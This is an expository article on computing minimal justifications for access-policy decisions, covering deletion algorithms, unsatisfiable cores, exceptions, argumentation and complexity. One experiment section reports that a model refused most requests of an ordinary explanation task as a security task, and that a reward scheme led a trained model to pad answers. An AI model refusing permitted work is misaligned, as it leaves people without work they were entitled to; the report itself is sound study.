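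A trace of this kind can include statements that the conclusion doesn't need. To paraphrase an example from Horridge, suppose one statement is "every A is a B and has a part that is both C and not C" and another is "nothing is a B". The first statement alone proves that there can be no A, because no part can be both C and not C. But a reasoner that checks B first will reach the same conclusion from both statements and include both in the trace. The usual remedy is to run the deletion algorithm, or divide and conquer, on the trace. Peñaloza calls this combination the *grey-box* approach and notes that the trace is usually much smaller than the original set and already close to a justification.

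Black-box methods work with any reasoner and benefit from every improvement to it. Of the five mainstream ontology reasoners that Horridge lists, only Pellet supported tracing. Policy gates are often simpler programs, and a gate that logs which rules matched already has a rough trace. A trace is also useful for an audit because, even after reduction, it contains only statements that the gate used, whereas a black-box method may return a reason that the gate never used.

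### Unsatisfiable cores

A satisfiability (SAT) solver, or an SMT solver like the one behind Amazon's checks, can confirm a refusal by finding a contradiction among the rules, the facts and the claim that the policy does *not* block the request. Many solvers can then return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the formulas that is contradictory on its own.

Like a trace, a core is a by-product of the solver's search, and it often contains formulas that the contradiction doesn't need. Getting a minimal unsatisfiable subset from it takes a further reduction, which *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) calls "shrink". Deletion is the most common way to do this for general propositional formulas, according to *Efficient MUS Enumeration of Horn Formulae with Applications to Axiom Pinpointing* (2015). The effort generally depends on the number of formulas in the starting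 set, as *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) points out, so a small core is a useful start even when it isn't minimal.

If the reduced core contains the claim that the policy does not block the request, removing that claim leaves a justification. If it doesn't, the rules and facts in the core contradict one another. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the solver's proof gives no support for the refusal, and somebody should repair the statements before anyone relies on the decision.

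Shrinking also doesn't guarantee the best reason. Someone might give each statement a weight, for example based on how hard it is to read, and want the explanation with the lowest total weight. According to *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023), a minimal set found by ordinary means may not be that explanation, and making many attempts only improves the odds of finding it.

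### What it costs

Deletion calls the reasoner once for each statement, and divide and conquer also needs at most polynomially many calls. Koopmann concludes that, for the ontology languages in his tutorial, computing one justification is no harder than deciding the entailment. For simple rules like r1 to r5, both tasks take polynomial time.

Peñaloza mentions an exception for propositional formulas in the standard form that SAT solvers use. For these formulas, researchers believe that deciding whether a given set is a justification is somewhat harder than deciding entailment, because it requires proving both that the whole set entails the conclusion and that no smaller part of it does. In practice, this still takes a modest number of calls to the solver.

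Horridge measured running times on 72 ontologies from BioPortal, a public collection of biomedical ontologies. He drew up to 500 entailments at random from each and computed up to 50 justifications per entailment, one at a time, on a laptop of the period. He excluded one ontology from the analysis because reasoning with it was too slow. For the vast majority of the others, finding a single justification took well under a second for every entailment tested. Glass-box tracing was on average 2.89 times faster than the black-box method, and roughly ten to twenty times faster in three ontologies. In the slowest ontology, the black-box method needed more than 10 seconds for a quarter of the entailments and just over 120 seconds for the hardest 1%, while the glass-box method always finished within 10 seconds.

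For most ontologies, expanding the set step by step took about as long as starting from the whole module. It was almost ten times faster for one ontology and slower for twelve.

Contradictory ontologies were harder, partly because the guarantee behind modules fails for them. Horridge tested 17 of them and found at least one justification for the contradiction in each, usually in about a second or less. But in three of the ontologies, the black-box method averaged between 106 and 200 seconds per justification, compared with 1.4 to 4.1 seconds with tracing.

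These ontologies have up to hundreds of thousands of statements, often in languages much more complex than a typical policy needs. The medical policy that Mondl and colleagues translated has 88 rules. If each check takes a few milliseconds, plain deletion should take less than a second on a policy of that size and a few dozen facts. A gate could therefore compute a justification for every refusal as it happens.

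### Can a language model find the reason by experiment?

A company might still want a language model to write its explanations, and the model may have no access to the policy. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether a model without that access can find a minimal sufficient reason by experimenting.

The gate has nine rules. Eight each block requests that meet some combination of two or three conditions, and the ninth allows all other requests. One rule, for example, blocks requests in which an outbound tool would send credentials to a public or unknown domain. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the target domain, the user's role and the number of earlier violations. The model is given one request, the gate's decision and the possible values of each feature, but not the rules. It has thirty turns and two tools, one that returns the gate's decision on an altered request and one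 that reports whether a proposed set of features is sufficient for the original decision. Because the researchers could enumerate all possible requests, they knew every correct answer and could grade the models exactly.

A blocked e-mail from the experiment shows why the task is hard. The message contained credentials and was going to a public web domain. It also contained personal data, had a declared intent of "destructive", and came from an unauthenticated session with two earlier violations. The only minimal sufficient reason for the block was the combination of the tool, the domain and the credentials, although the other features also look alarming. The deletion algorithm found this reason by testing each of the ten features once. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, checked the credentials with the domain, and later added the personal data to that pair. Both sets were insufficient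 because neither included the tool.

Across 120 requests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, found an exact minimal reason 58% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so 16% of the time. Its answers were sufficient 94% of the time, but it typically cited about two features too many. Adding an instruction to remove any feature whose removal leaves the set sufficient raised Haiku's rate to 75% and Flash-Lite's to 43%. This instruction describes the deletion algorithm, which the models evidently didn't apply reliably without being told.

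Sonnet 5 scored only 50%, or 51% with the instruction, mostly because of formatting errors. On 55 of the 120 requests it twice replied in prose instead of the required JSON, and the test software recorded an empty answer. When it gave an answer, it was exact 92% of the time without the instruction and 94% with it. Those were mostly the easier requests, and Haiku reached 95% on the same ones. Claude Opus 5 was right on all 21 requests it answered, but it refused the other 99 as a security task, so its score is little evidence of its ability. The researchers switched off extended thinking for every model, so the results don't establish a limit on what models can do.

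A simple heuristic that changes one feature at a time and cites those whose change reverses the decision did almost as well as Haiku did without the instruction. It was exact on 52% of a smaller set of 64 requests. It fails when a decision has several independent reasons. In Case A it would cite nothing, because no fact belongs to all three justifications.

### A trained model that learned a schedule

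Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 2,000 recorded runs of the deletion algorithm. It found an exact minimal reason for 92% of the 64 requests on the gate used for training. Haiku with the added instruction did so for 81% of the same requests, but the difference is inconclusive with so few cases.

On three public policies that the small model had never seen, the share of its answers that were exact fell to 48%, while 94% were still sufficient. Haiku with the instruction was exact on all 47 requests from these policies that were given to both models. The small model had apparently learned to make about ten checks, one for each feature of its original gate, rather than to keep removing features until no more could be removed. It and a similarly trained model made ten checks even on a policy with only three features, where three checks would have been enough.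 Its answers on new policies are therefore usually sufficient but often include unnecessary facts, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone which facts those are.

Further training with rewards didn't solve the problem. The researchers started from another copy of the small model, trained on the exact answers from Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Their first scoring scheme gave too much credit for sufficiency, and within 25 training steps exact answers fell from 58% to 33%, while the average number of surplus features rose from 0.5 to 2. A corrected scheme penalised padding, but the score on held-out requests rose only from 53% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone who grades written explanations on whether the cited facts are sufficient should expect the same padding unless they also penalise unnecessary facts.

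### When to compute and when to search

The deletion algorithm was exact on every request and used ten checks for each. It used the same sufficiency tool as the models, so any company that can provide the tool can also run the algorithm. If the policy is executable, the company should therefore compute the reason and use a language model, if at all, to put it into words. A model can also suggest a small starting set or a sensible order of deletion. The reasoner then checks the suggestion, so a bad one wastes time but can't make the justification false.

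Searching makes more sense for someone outside the company who can submit requests and see decisions but can't inspect the rules. Without a sufficiency tool, they can disprove a proposed reason with a single altered request that keeps the cited facts and gets a different decision. To prove the reason, they would have to try every combination of the other facts, which is possible for the test gate's 124,416 requests but not when a request includes free text. A model that chooses its experiments well could be valuable here. Its answer would still be a hypothesis, and the record should list the altered requests that failed to refute it.

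## Explaining permissions, exceptions and defaults

The worked examples so far have all been refusals, which are easier to explain than permissions because a refusal follows as soon as one blocking rule applies. Rules r1 to r5 only forbid things, so a permission under them means that no blocking rule applied, and the rules don't entail that.

### Case B

Case B is a request that the gate should allow:

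- **b1:** The file is an invoice.
- **b2:** The recipient's domain is approved.
- **b3:** The file contains no credentials.
- **b4:** The sender is an employee, and so not a contractor.
- **b5:** The file is not confidential.

None of the blocking rules applies, yet the five rules and five facts together don't entail a permission. All ten statements could also be true at a company that forbids all file transfers on Tuesdays, for example. To exclude situations like that, the policy needs three more statements:

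- **d1:** The policy permits every request that it does not block.
- **d2:** The policy blocks a request only if the conditions of r1, r3 or r5 hold.
- **d3:** A recipient is external only if its domain is not approved.

The permission now follows, and we can find the reasons for it by checking what defeats each of the three blocking rules. Rule r1 blocks customer data sent to an external recipient. This file is an invoice, so it contains customer data, and only the approved domain (b2) can defeat r1. Rule r3 applies only if the file contains credentials and the recipient is external. b2 defeats this rule too, so we don't also need the lack of credentials as a reason. Rule r5 applies only if the file is confidential and the recipient is a contractor, so either b4 or b5 is enough to defeat it.

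Case B therefore has two minimal sufficient reasons. One is that the domain is approved and the sender is an employee ({b2, b4}), and the other is that the domain is approved and the file is not confidential ({b2, b5}). Neither includes the absence of credentials, although a person explaining the decision would probably mention it.

The full justifications are {d1, d2, d3, b2, b4} and {d1, d2, d3, b2, b5}. Neither contains r1, r3 or r5, because the permission depends on d2, the claim that there are no other grounds for blocking. This makes permissions more fragile than refusals. Each blocking rule the company adds makes d2 out of date, but J1 remains a justification. Translation errors also do more damage to permissions. If the translation omits r3, J1 and J2 remain intact, but d2 misstates the real policy, which puts every permission that relies on it in doubt.

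### Why permissions have longer reasons

In the gate that Arunkumar and colleagues built, minimal sufficient reasons contain two or three features for a block and three to six for a permission. Fixing the features in one applicable blocking rule guarantees a block, but guaranteeing a permission requires fixing enough features to defeat all eight blocking rules.

One fact can defeat several rules. A request for read access only defeats the three rules that concern write or admin access. A routine intent defeats the rules about destructive actions, external sharing and bulk exports. A tool that no rule mentions defeats the remaining two, which concern leaked credentials and payments. Together, these three facts guarantee that the request is permitted because they defeat every rule.

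The reason for any permission from this gate must include at least three features, because it has to defeat three rules that have no feature in common. The payments rule depends on the tool and the authorisation level, the rule against repeat offenders depends on earlier violations and the level of access, and the rule about interns depends on role, intent and financial data. In the experiment with language models, 32 of the 120 requests had no reason shorter than four features. All 32 must have been permissions, since a block never needs more than three.

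Justifications for permissions and refusals differ in length because of the policy's default. If a policy blocks whatever it doesn't explicitly permit, a single rule can justify a permission, but justifying a refusal may require showing that no permitting rule applies.

### Permissions by rule, by default and by exception

Some permissions come from an explicit rule, such as "anyone may send the published price list to anyone". If nothing can override that rule, the justification consists of the rule and the fact that the file is the price list, and it works just like the justification for a refusal. Case B is a permission by default. The company may have intended to allow such a request, or nobody may have thought of it, so the record should show that no explicit rule granted the permission.

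A permission can also be an exception to a prohibition. Suppose the company changes r5 as follows:

- **r5′:** If a file is confidential and its sender is a contractor, block it, unless a manager has approved the transfer.

A contractor now sends a confidential invoice to an approved domain, with a manager's approval. The only minimal sufficient reason for the permission is that the domain is approved and a manager approved the transfer. This reason omits the contractor and the confidential file because the transfer would be permitted without them, but they are why it needed approval. If a manager had needlessly approved Case B, the same two facts would be a reason there too. An auditor therefore can't tell from these reasons how often managers waive r5′. The record should also name any prohibition whose other conditions were met and the exception that cancelled it.

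### How an exception breaks a justification

Exceptions also undermine the definition of a justification, which assumes that adding statements never removes a conclusion. If the gate treats an approval as absent unless it finds one, then r5′, f3 (the sender is a contractor) and f4 (the file is confidential) entail a refusal, but adding f7 (a manager has approved the transfer) removes that conclusion.

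The problem is harder to see when the decision stays the same. If r5′ replaces r5 in Case A and f7 is added, the policy still blocks the request because of the customer data and the credentials. The set {r5′, f3, f4} entails a refusal by itself, and no smaller part of it does, so it meets both conditions in the definition of a justification. But it is not a reason for this refusal, because the manager's approval cancelled it.

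The deletion algorithm can return this false reason even when the reasoner answers every question correctly. If the algorithm tests f7 first, it finds that the refusal follows without the approval and deletes f7, which brings r5′ back into force. If it then tests the other statements in the order r1 to r5′ and f1 to f6, it ends with {r5′, f3, f4}.

### Stating absences as facts

The simplest repair is to turn "unless a manager has approved" into an ordinary condition, "and no manager has approved", and to require every case to state whether a manager approved. If none did, the justification becomes {r5′, f3, f4, n}, where n is the fact that no manager has approved the transfer. If one did, n is false and this justification doesn't exist. The reasoning is monotonic again. Black-box methods for justifications work in any monotonic formalism, as Koopmann points out, so the algorithms for finding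 one justification need no changes. Statements d2 and d3 apply the same repair to the rules themselves.

The explanations become longer, since every refusal under a rule with five exceptions needs five negative facts, each with a source. "No manager has approved" may mean only that the gate searched one database and found nothing, while the approval was in someone's inbox. It is safer to record which database the gate searched and when.

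### Using the decision function

A second repair leaves the policy unchanged and computes minimal sufficient reasons from its decisions. A sufficient set must guarantee the decision whether or not a request has an approval, so the definition accounts for exceptions automatically. In Case A with the approval, {f3, f4} is not sufficient. Without the approval, the reason is {f3, f4, n}.

A sufficient set of facts also stays sufficient when more facts are added, however many exceptions the policy has, so the deletion algorithm still works for the facts. But these reasons contain no rules, so an auditor can't see which exception mattered.

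Some rules depend on what happened earlier in a session. If a rule forbids an agent from sending e-mail after it has read a secret file, an e-mail is permitted because the agent read no secret file at any previous step. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, extend minimal sufficient reasons to systems that run indefinitely. Their example is an unfair scheduler that never grants access to user 2 once user 1 has made a request. If both users make requests at every step, a minimal sufficient reason for user 2 never getting access is that user 1 made a request at the first step. They also allow a reason to be a property of the whole history, such as "user 1 makes a request at some point". For the e-mail rule, a record could likewise contain the single statement that the agent has read no secret file in this session, instead of a list of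 every step.

### Reasons that survive every addition

Strengthening the definition can keep the rules in the explanation without rewriting them. *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Thimm and Ulbricht, 2017) does this for contradictions. One of its examples is a two-line program containing the rule "conclude *a* unless *a* or *b* holds" and the fact *b*. The rule alone is inconsistent because it requires *a* if *a* doesn't hold, but no longer supports *a* if it does. Adding *b* switches the rule off, so the whole program is consistent and needs no repair.

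They therefore call a subset H of a set of statements K *strongly inconsistent* if every subset of K that contains H is inconsistent. No subset in the example is strongly inconsistent. They prove that minimal strongly inconsistent subsets relate to repairs in any logic in the same way that minimal inconsistent subsets do in a monotonic logic. *Strong Explanations for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka and Ulbricht, 2019) applies the idea to explanations.

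For a refusal, the decision must likewise follow from the cited statements, and it must still follow whichever other statements of the policy and case we add. In Case A with the approval, {r5′, f3, f4} fails this test because the refusal no longer follows once we add f7. J1 and J3 pass because r1 and r3 have no exceptions. A set that passes still passes if we add more statements to it, so the deletion algorithm works again if each check tests for this stronger property.

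Those checks can take a lot of computation. Case A now has twelve statements and J1 has five, so there are 2⁷ = 128 sets to check, where one check was enough before. An ordinary justification can be checked on its own, but an auditor needs all twelve statements to verify this one, because something else in the file could cancel it.

### Priorities between rules

Many policies have no "unless" clauses and settle conflicts between rules by a general principle. Under *deny-overrides*, a request is blocked if any blocking rule applies, even if other rules permit it. Under *first match*, the gate checks the rules in order and follows the first one that applies.

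Suppose the company restores the original r5 and adds a separate rule p, which permits any transfer that a manager has approved. The table gives the decision and its minimal sufficient reasons for Case A under three arrangements, where n again means that there is no approval and f7 means that there is one. By default, the policy permits requests that match no rule.

| Arrangement | Without approval | With approval |
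|---|---|---|
| First match, p at the top | Blocked: {f1, f2, n}, {f3, f4, n}, {f2, f6, n} | Permitted: {f7} |
| First match, p after r1 and r3 but before r5 | Blocked: {f1, f2}, {f2, f6}, {f3, f4, n} | Blocked: {f1, f2}, {f2, f6} |
| Deny-overrides | Blocked: {f1, f2}, {f3, f4}, {f2, f6} | Blocked: {f1, f2}, {f3, f4}, {f2, f6} |

With rule p at the top, a single fact is enough to justify a permission, and every reason for a refusal has to include the lack of approval. Under deny-overrides, p has no effect. The same rules and facts can therefore produce opposite decisions, so a record has to include how the policy combines its rules.

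Under first match, a reason has to exclude only the earlier rules that would have given the opposite decision. In Arunkumar and colleagues' gate, all eight blocking rules come before the default permission. Reordering the blocking rules could change which rule appears in a log, but it would not change the decisions or the minimal sufficient reasons.

### When specific rules beat general ones

People often write a general rule and a more specific one that conflicts with it, and expect readers to follow the specific one. Logics of *defeasible reasoning* formalise this habit with statements about what is typically true. *Propositional Defeasible Explanation* (Morris, 2021) uses the example of a penguin called Max. Birds typically fly, penguins typically do not, and penguins are birds. If these were all strict rules, Max would both fly and not fly.

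A method called *rational closure* ranks the statements by how specific they are. When a question leads to a contradiction of this kind, the method drops the most general rank and tries again. Here it drops "birds typically fly", and the remaining statements entail that Max does not fly. The ordinary justification computed from them is that Max is a penguin and penguins typically do not fly. Morris calls this a *weak justification*. It is short and correct, but it doesn't show the reader that a general rule about birds was set aside, which may be the most important information in an audit of exceptions.

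Dropping a whole rank can also remove rules unrelated to the conflict. Suppose a policy typically blocks contractors' confidential transfers and typically logs them, but typically doesn't block those that a manager has approved. For approved transfers, rational closure drops both general rules, including the duty to log. A more permissive method, *lexicographic closure*, removes as few statements as possible, so it keeps the logging rule. It considers every way of removing that number of statements and accepts only what follows in every case. Each alternative has its own justifications, and Morris warns that merging them into one list can lose information about why the conclusion holds.

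Chama, Wang and colleagues (2024) extend justifications under rational closure to ALC, a standard description logic, but their implementation so far covers only propositional logic. Everett, Morris and Meyer (2022), in *Explanation for KLM-Style Defeasible Reasoning*, apply Brewka and Ulbricht's stronger requirement and give an algorithm for rational closure. Imrie, in *Justifications for KLM-style defeasible reasoning*, surveys both approaches and concludes that the field still lacks a more general definition and benchmarks that compare the algorithms. For now, a company that controls the wording of its policy is safer writing out the exceptions.

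### Explanations as arguments

Another approach represents a decision as a dispute. An *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments, some of which attack others. An argument stands if all its attackers fall, and falls if any attacker stands. In the contractor's approved transfer, r5′ attacks the permission and the manager's approval attacks r5′. The explanation would be "r5′ would have blocked this, but a manager approved it", which includes the prohibition that the minimal sufficient reason left out. Imrie (2026) describes assumption-based argumentation, a version that consists of rules, assumptions and the contraries of those assumptions. In this example, "No manager has approved" would be an assumption, and the recorded approval would be its contrary.

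The *but-for test* is a common way to find out which arguments mattered. An argument passes if the outcome would have been different without it. The test has the same weakness as the heuristic that changes one feature at a time. In Case B, only the approved domain passes, and it isn't enough to guarantee the permission. The employee and the non-confidential file both fail because removing either one leaves the other to support the permission.

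*Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) addresses this problem and a related one, in which a backup takes over when the real cause is removed. Suppose a deputy's approval of a transfer counts only if the manager hasn't approved it, and both approve. The deputy's approval has no effect. Without the manager's approval, the deputy's would have counted and the transfer would still have gone ahead, so the manager's approval fails the but-for test. Liu and colleagues' test can hold some arguments at their actual status. If the deputy's approval is kept without effect, removing the manager's approval leads to a refusal, so the manager's approval is correctly identified as the cause. The test can also change several arguments at once, which deals with cases like the employee and the non-confidential file.

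### Explaining why a decision does not follow

There is no justification to show when a reasoner finds that the policy supports neither a refusal nor a permission, or when a tester wants to know why a rule failed to block something. Koopmann describes two alternatives for these cases, counterexamples and abduction.

A *counterexample* is a situation in which all the statements are true and the conclusion is false. Before we add d1 to d3, the company that forbids transfers on Tuesdays is a counterexample to the permission in Case B. Amazon's SATISFIABLE result includes such a scenario. A counterexample proves that the conclusion doesn't follow, but the reader still has to work out what is missing.

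Given a set of statements K and a conclusion c that K doesn't entail, *abduction* looks directly for the missing statements, a set H that is consistent with K and together with K entails c. Koopmann adds that H shouldn't entail c by itself, since otherwise "the policy blocks this request" would count as an explanation of why the policy blocks it.

Suppose a tester has r1 to r5 and the facts of Case B, but not d1 to d3, and asks what would lead to a refusal. "The recipient is external" qualifies because, although r2 makes recipients with unapproved domains external, nothing prevents a recipient with an approved domain from being external too. "The domain is not approved" does not qualify, because it contradicts b2. The first suggestion is odd but useful, because it shows that half of the definition of "external" is missing. Once the tester adds d3, that suggestion contradicts the facts and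 no longer qualifies.

Logical conditions alone can't separate helpful suggestions from useless ones. Koopmann compares two examples with identical structure. It is informative to say that a computer is infected because it is vulnerable and has been in contact with a worm, but not that a person is a corona patient because the person is a patient and has the coronavirus. One remedy is to restrict the vocabulary that suggestions can use. For example, an explanation of why a pizza isn't classed as vegetarian can mention particular toppings but not the category "vegetarian topping". A company explaining a decision to a user could likewise allow only facts that appear in requests and exclude derived terms such as "external", though someone debugging the policy would want to keep those terms.

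The difficulty depends heavily on the language. In a simple ontology language that can't express contradictions, a program can, in polynomial time, add every candidate statement at once and then remove the unnecessary ones with an algorithm for finding one justification. If the language can express that two descriptions exclude each other, some problems have only exponentially large solutions. The task is usually easier for a policy gate, because each request has a short, fixed list of facts to try.

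Abduction can also suggest missing rules. In the parental-leave example, the rule needed to refuse someone with six months' service could be "only employees with more than twelve months' service are eligible" or "nobody in their first year is eligible". These rules treat an employee with exactly twelve months' service differently. A program can find both, but the company has to decide which one it meant.

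## When a decision has several justifications

Case A has three justifications, and one run of the deletion algorithm returns only one of them. A program can usually find the others quickly. But the number of justifications can grow exponentially with the length of the policy, so some decisions have far too many to list.

### How many there can be

Horridge presents a family of ontologies, taken from work by Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn, in which 3n statements give a single conclusion 2ⁿ justifications. For each i from 1 to n there are three statements:

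Aᵢ₋₁ → Bᵢ ∧ Cᵢ,  Bᵢ → Aᵢ,  Cᵢ → Aᵢ.

The conclusion is A₀ → Aₙ. For n = 3, a company might write them like this:

1. An invoice contains a name and an address.
2. A file that contains a name is personal.
3. A file that contains an address is personal.
4. A personal file falls under privacy law and under the customer contract.
5. A file under privacy law is restricted.
6. A file under the customer contract is restricted.
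7. A restricted file is subject to an export ban and a legal hold.
8. Block any file subject to an export ban.
9. Block any file subject to a legal hold.

Together these rules block every invoice. Each justification contains statements 1, 4 and 7, plus one from each of the pairs 2 and 3, 5 and 6, and 8 and 9. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 justifications with six statements each. With n = 30 there are 90 statements and 1,073,741,824 justifications. The medical policy that Mondl and colleagues translated has about 90 statements.

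Splitting statements 1, 4 and 7 into two rules each still leaves eight justifications. But if we hold the policy fixed, all eight reduce to one minimal sufficient reason, that the file is an invoice.

A small number of facts can also produce a large number of minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a rule blocks any payment that fails all ten of the company's checks, and a payment can fail each check in two ways. A payment that fails every check in both ways has 20 relevant facts but 1,024 minimal sufficient reasons.

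### The hitting set tree

The standard method for finding every justification comes from Raymond Reiter, who published it in 1987 for diagnosing faulty systems such as electronic circuits. It starts from one justification, removes one of its members from the full set of statements, and searches what remains for another:

1. Find any justification and put it at the root of a tree.
2. Draw a branch for each of its members. On that branch, remove the member from the full set.
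3. If the remaining statements still entail the conclusion, find a justification among them, put it at the end of the branch, and repeat step 2 from there. Statements removed higher up stay removed.
4. If they no longer entail the conclusion, the branch ends.

If the program in Case A uses the deletion algorithm and always tests the rules before the facts, the root is J2 = {r5, f3, f4}, and the tree grows as follows.

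| Statements removed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | J2 |
| r5 | J3 |
| f3, or f4 | J3 again |
| r5 and r2, or r5 and f2 | No refusal |
| r5 and r3 | J1 |
| r5 and f6 | J1 again |
| r5, r3 and any member of J1 | No refusal |

The branches that begin with f3 and f4 continue just like the one that begins with r5. The full tree has 46 nodes, but the program has to search for a justification only three times. It can reuse any justification it has already found that contains none of the removed statements. It can also skip a branch if another branch has removed exactly the same statements, or if the removed statements include a set that has already ended a branch. For example, removing r5 and r2 ends the refusal, so the program doesn't need to test removing r5, r3 and r2.

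This search finds every justification. Suppose the tree is complete but lacks some justification J. No justification contains another, so the one at the root has a member that is not in J, and the branch that removes that member leaves all of J in place. Such a branch exists at every later node too, so some path never removes any member of J. But every path ends where the conclusion no longer follows, which is impossible while all of J remains.

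### Justifications and repairs

The branches that end the refusal are useful too. A set of statements whose removal stops the conclusion from following is a *repair*, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. (Horridge uses the word this way. Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *Union and Intersection of all Justifications*, call the removed set a diagnosis and use "repair" for what is left.)

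The conclusion still follows as long as one justification is intact, so a repair has to remove at least one member of every justification. A set that contains at least one member of each justification is called a *hitting set* of the justifications. The minimal repairs are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

If we hold the policy fixed and remove only facts, a repair in Case A must remove at least one fact from each of the sets {f1, f2}, {f3, f4} and {f2, f6}. Removing f2 is enough for the first and third sets, and removing either f3 or f4 is enough for the second. If we keep f2, we must remove both f1 and f6, along with either f3 or f4. Case A therefore has four minimal repairs: {f2, f3}, {f2, f4}, {f1, f3, f6} and {f1, f4, f6}. If we can remove rules as well, there are 24.

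The minimal hitting sets of those four repairs are in turn the original justifications, {f1, f2}, {f3, f4} and {f2, f6}. The list of justifications and the list of minimal repairs each determine the other, but one may be much shorter. In the family with 3n statements, a minimal repair removes either the first statement of one stage or both of that stage's other statements, so there are only 2n minimal repairs. For n = 10, there are 20 minimal repairs and 1,024 justifications. Conversely, ten justifications of two statements each, with no statements in common, have 1,024 minimal repairs.

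### What is easy and what is hard

Peñaloza and Sertkaya (2017), in *Understanding the Complexity of Axiom Pinpointing in Lightweight Description Logics*, worked out how hard the main questions about justifications are for ontology languages in which ordinary reasoning is fast. The table covers three kinds of rules. The simplest have one condition and one conclusion (p → q). *Horn rules*, as Peñaloza and Sertkaya use the term, may have several conditions but have one conclusion. Rules in EL, the family of languages behind SNOMED CT, can also have several conclusions and refer to related objects. "Easy" means a program can answer in polynomial time, and "hard" means it can't in general unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

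| Question | One condition | Horn | EL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one justification | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Does a given statement occur in any justification? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Is there a justification with at most k statements? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Is there one with at least k statements? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| How many justifications are there? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Is this list of justifications complete? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
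| List them all, in any order | Short waits | Short waits | Hard |

"Short waits" means that the time before each new justification is polynomial in the size of the policy, however many justifications there are. For EL, no algorithm can list all the justifications in time polynomial in the combined size of the policy and the list, unless P = NP.

The results in the first two columns also hold for several members of DL-Lite, a family of ontology languages designed for querying large databases. The results for one-condition rules apply to DL-Lite_core and DL-Lite_krom, and those for Horn rules apply to DL-Lite_horn, so a program can list justifications efficiently in all three. But in DL-Lite_bool, which allows unrestricted use of "and" and "not", reasoning is already hard, and so is every problem in the table.

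The second row may be surprising, because p → q is about as simple as a rule can be. A set of such rules is like a map of one-way streets, and a justification for s → t is a route from s to t that never visits the same place twice. Suppose the rules are s → a, a → m, m → a and a → t. A route from s to t can use a → m, but it then has to return to a. The rules s → a and a → t are enough without that detour, so no justification contains a → m. In general, deciding whether a given rule lies on any route without repeats is NP-complete.

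Many policies avoid this difficulty because no chain of rules leads back to its start and every rule has only one conclusion. In such a policy, a rule belongs to some justification whenever its conditions follow from the facts and its conclusion leads to the decision through other rules whose conditions also follow. We can build the justification by keeping that rule and choosing one way to derive everything else the decision needs. Every chosen statement is necessary, because together they give only one way to derive each step.

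Case A meets both requirements once we split r4 in two. Writing one duty per statement helps both the reader and the program that lists justifications. A rule p → q ∧ r means the same as the pair p → q and p → r, but Peñaloza and Sertkaya show that listing justifications is probably harder when conclusions are grouped this way. Their proof relates the task to listing the minimal hitting sets of an arbitrary collection, for which nobody had found a polynomial method when they wrote.

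Horn rules also allow a better method than the hitting set tree. It orders the members of a justification so that each step relies only on earlier ones, such as f3, f4, r5 for J2. It then divides the rest of the search into one part for each member. Each part excludes its member and every alternative source for the conclusions of later members. The part for f4, for example, excludes f4 as well as r1 and r3, the blocking rules other than r5. Every other justification lies in exactly one part. J1 and J3 both lie in the part for r5, which excludes only r5. When applied again to J3 and then to J1, the method finds each justification exactly once and examines only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 parts. In the hitting set tree, J3 appears three times and J1 six times.

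Restricting the search to facts doesn't always make it easier. *Axiom Pinpointing is Hard*, an earlier paper by Peñaloza and Sertkaya that contains the first of these results, builds on two findings about a fixed policy of Horn rules. Deciding whether a given fact belongs to any minimal sufficient reason is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can list all the minimal sufficient reasons in time polynomial in the size of the input and the list, although one can do so for full justifications. A fact that appears in a justification can be unnecessary once the whole policy is available, as f4 was when the company added a rule against all contractors' files.

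### The first and last justification in an order

The order of the justifications also matters. Once all the statements are ranked, two justifications can be ordered by finding the highest-ranked statement that only one of them contains and putting that justification first. If the ranking is r1 to r5 and then f1 to f6, J1 comes first in Case A because it contains r1, J3 comes second because it contains r2, and J2 comes last.

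If the deletion algorithm tests statements in this order, it always returns the last justification, because it removes each high-ranked statement if it can. In all three kinds of language, the last justification is therefore easy to find, but the first is hard to find even when each rule has only one condition. When Peñaloza and Sertkaya first proved this, they didn't know whether a program could continue efficiently from the last justification to the one before it. They later proved that it can for Horn rules, although the program may need a lot of memory.

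In an audit, someone can keep a statement out of the record by ranking it first and running the deletion algorithm once, but checking whether that statement belongs to any justification may require solving an NP-complete problem.

### How many there are in practice

These results describe the worst cases, and ontologies in use are usually much easier. Horridge tried to find every justification for every non-trivial direct entailment of two common kinds in 72 BioPortal ontologies, with a limit of 10 minutes for each entailment. He found them all in 65 of the ontologies. In all but six ontologies, finding all the justifications took less than 10 seconds for 99% of the entailments.

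The method failed on some entailments in seven ontologies. The failure rate was under 1% in three of them, under 7% in three more, and 74% in the last. It was so high in the last because a single call to the reasoner could take minutes. In the other six, the usual problem was the size of the tree, which reached more than three million nodes in one ontology. The program still often found many justifications before time ran out, including 1,494 for one entailment.

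Entailments normally had several justifications. The average was one in only four ontologies, and the longest list the program completed had 837. That many were manageable because they overlapped heavily, so different branches of the hitting set tree often removed the same statements. By contrast, if n justifications have two members each and none in common, the tree has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, which is about four million for n = 21.

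Bail (2013), in *The Justificatory Structure of OWL Ontologies*, studied this overlap in a large collection of biomedical ontologies. Many entailments had several justifications, which often shared a core of statements or had the same structure with different terms. Bail proposed debugging strategies that use these patterns to save the user effort. In Case A, J1 and J3 also share a core, r2 and f2, which establish that the recipient is external. A record could state that once and then add that the file contained both customer data and credentials.

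Chen and colleagues found fewer justifications in 95 ontologies, each with fewer than 10,000 statements, from a 2014 competition between reasoners. More than 85% of the entailments had exactly one justification. Among the rest, the median was two and the maximum was 92.

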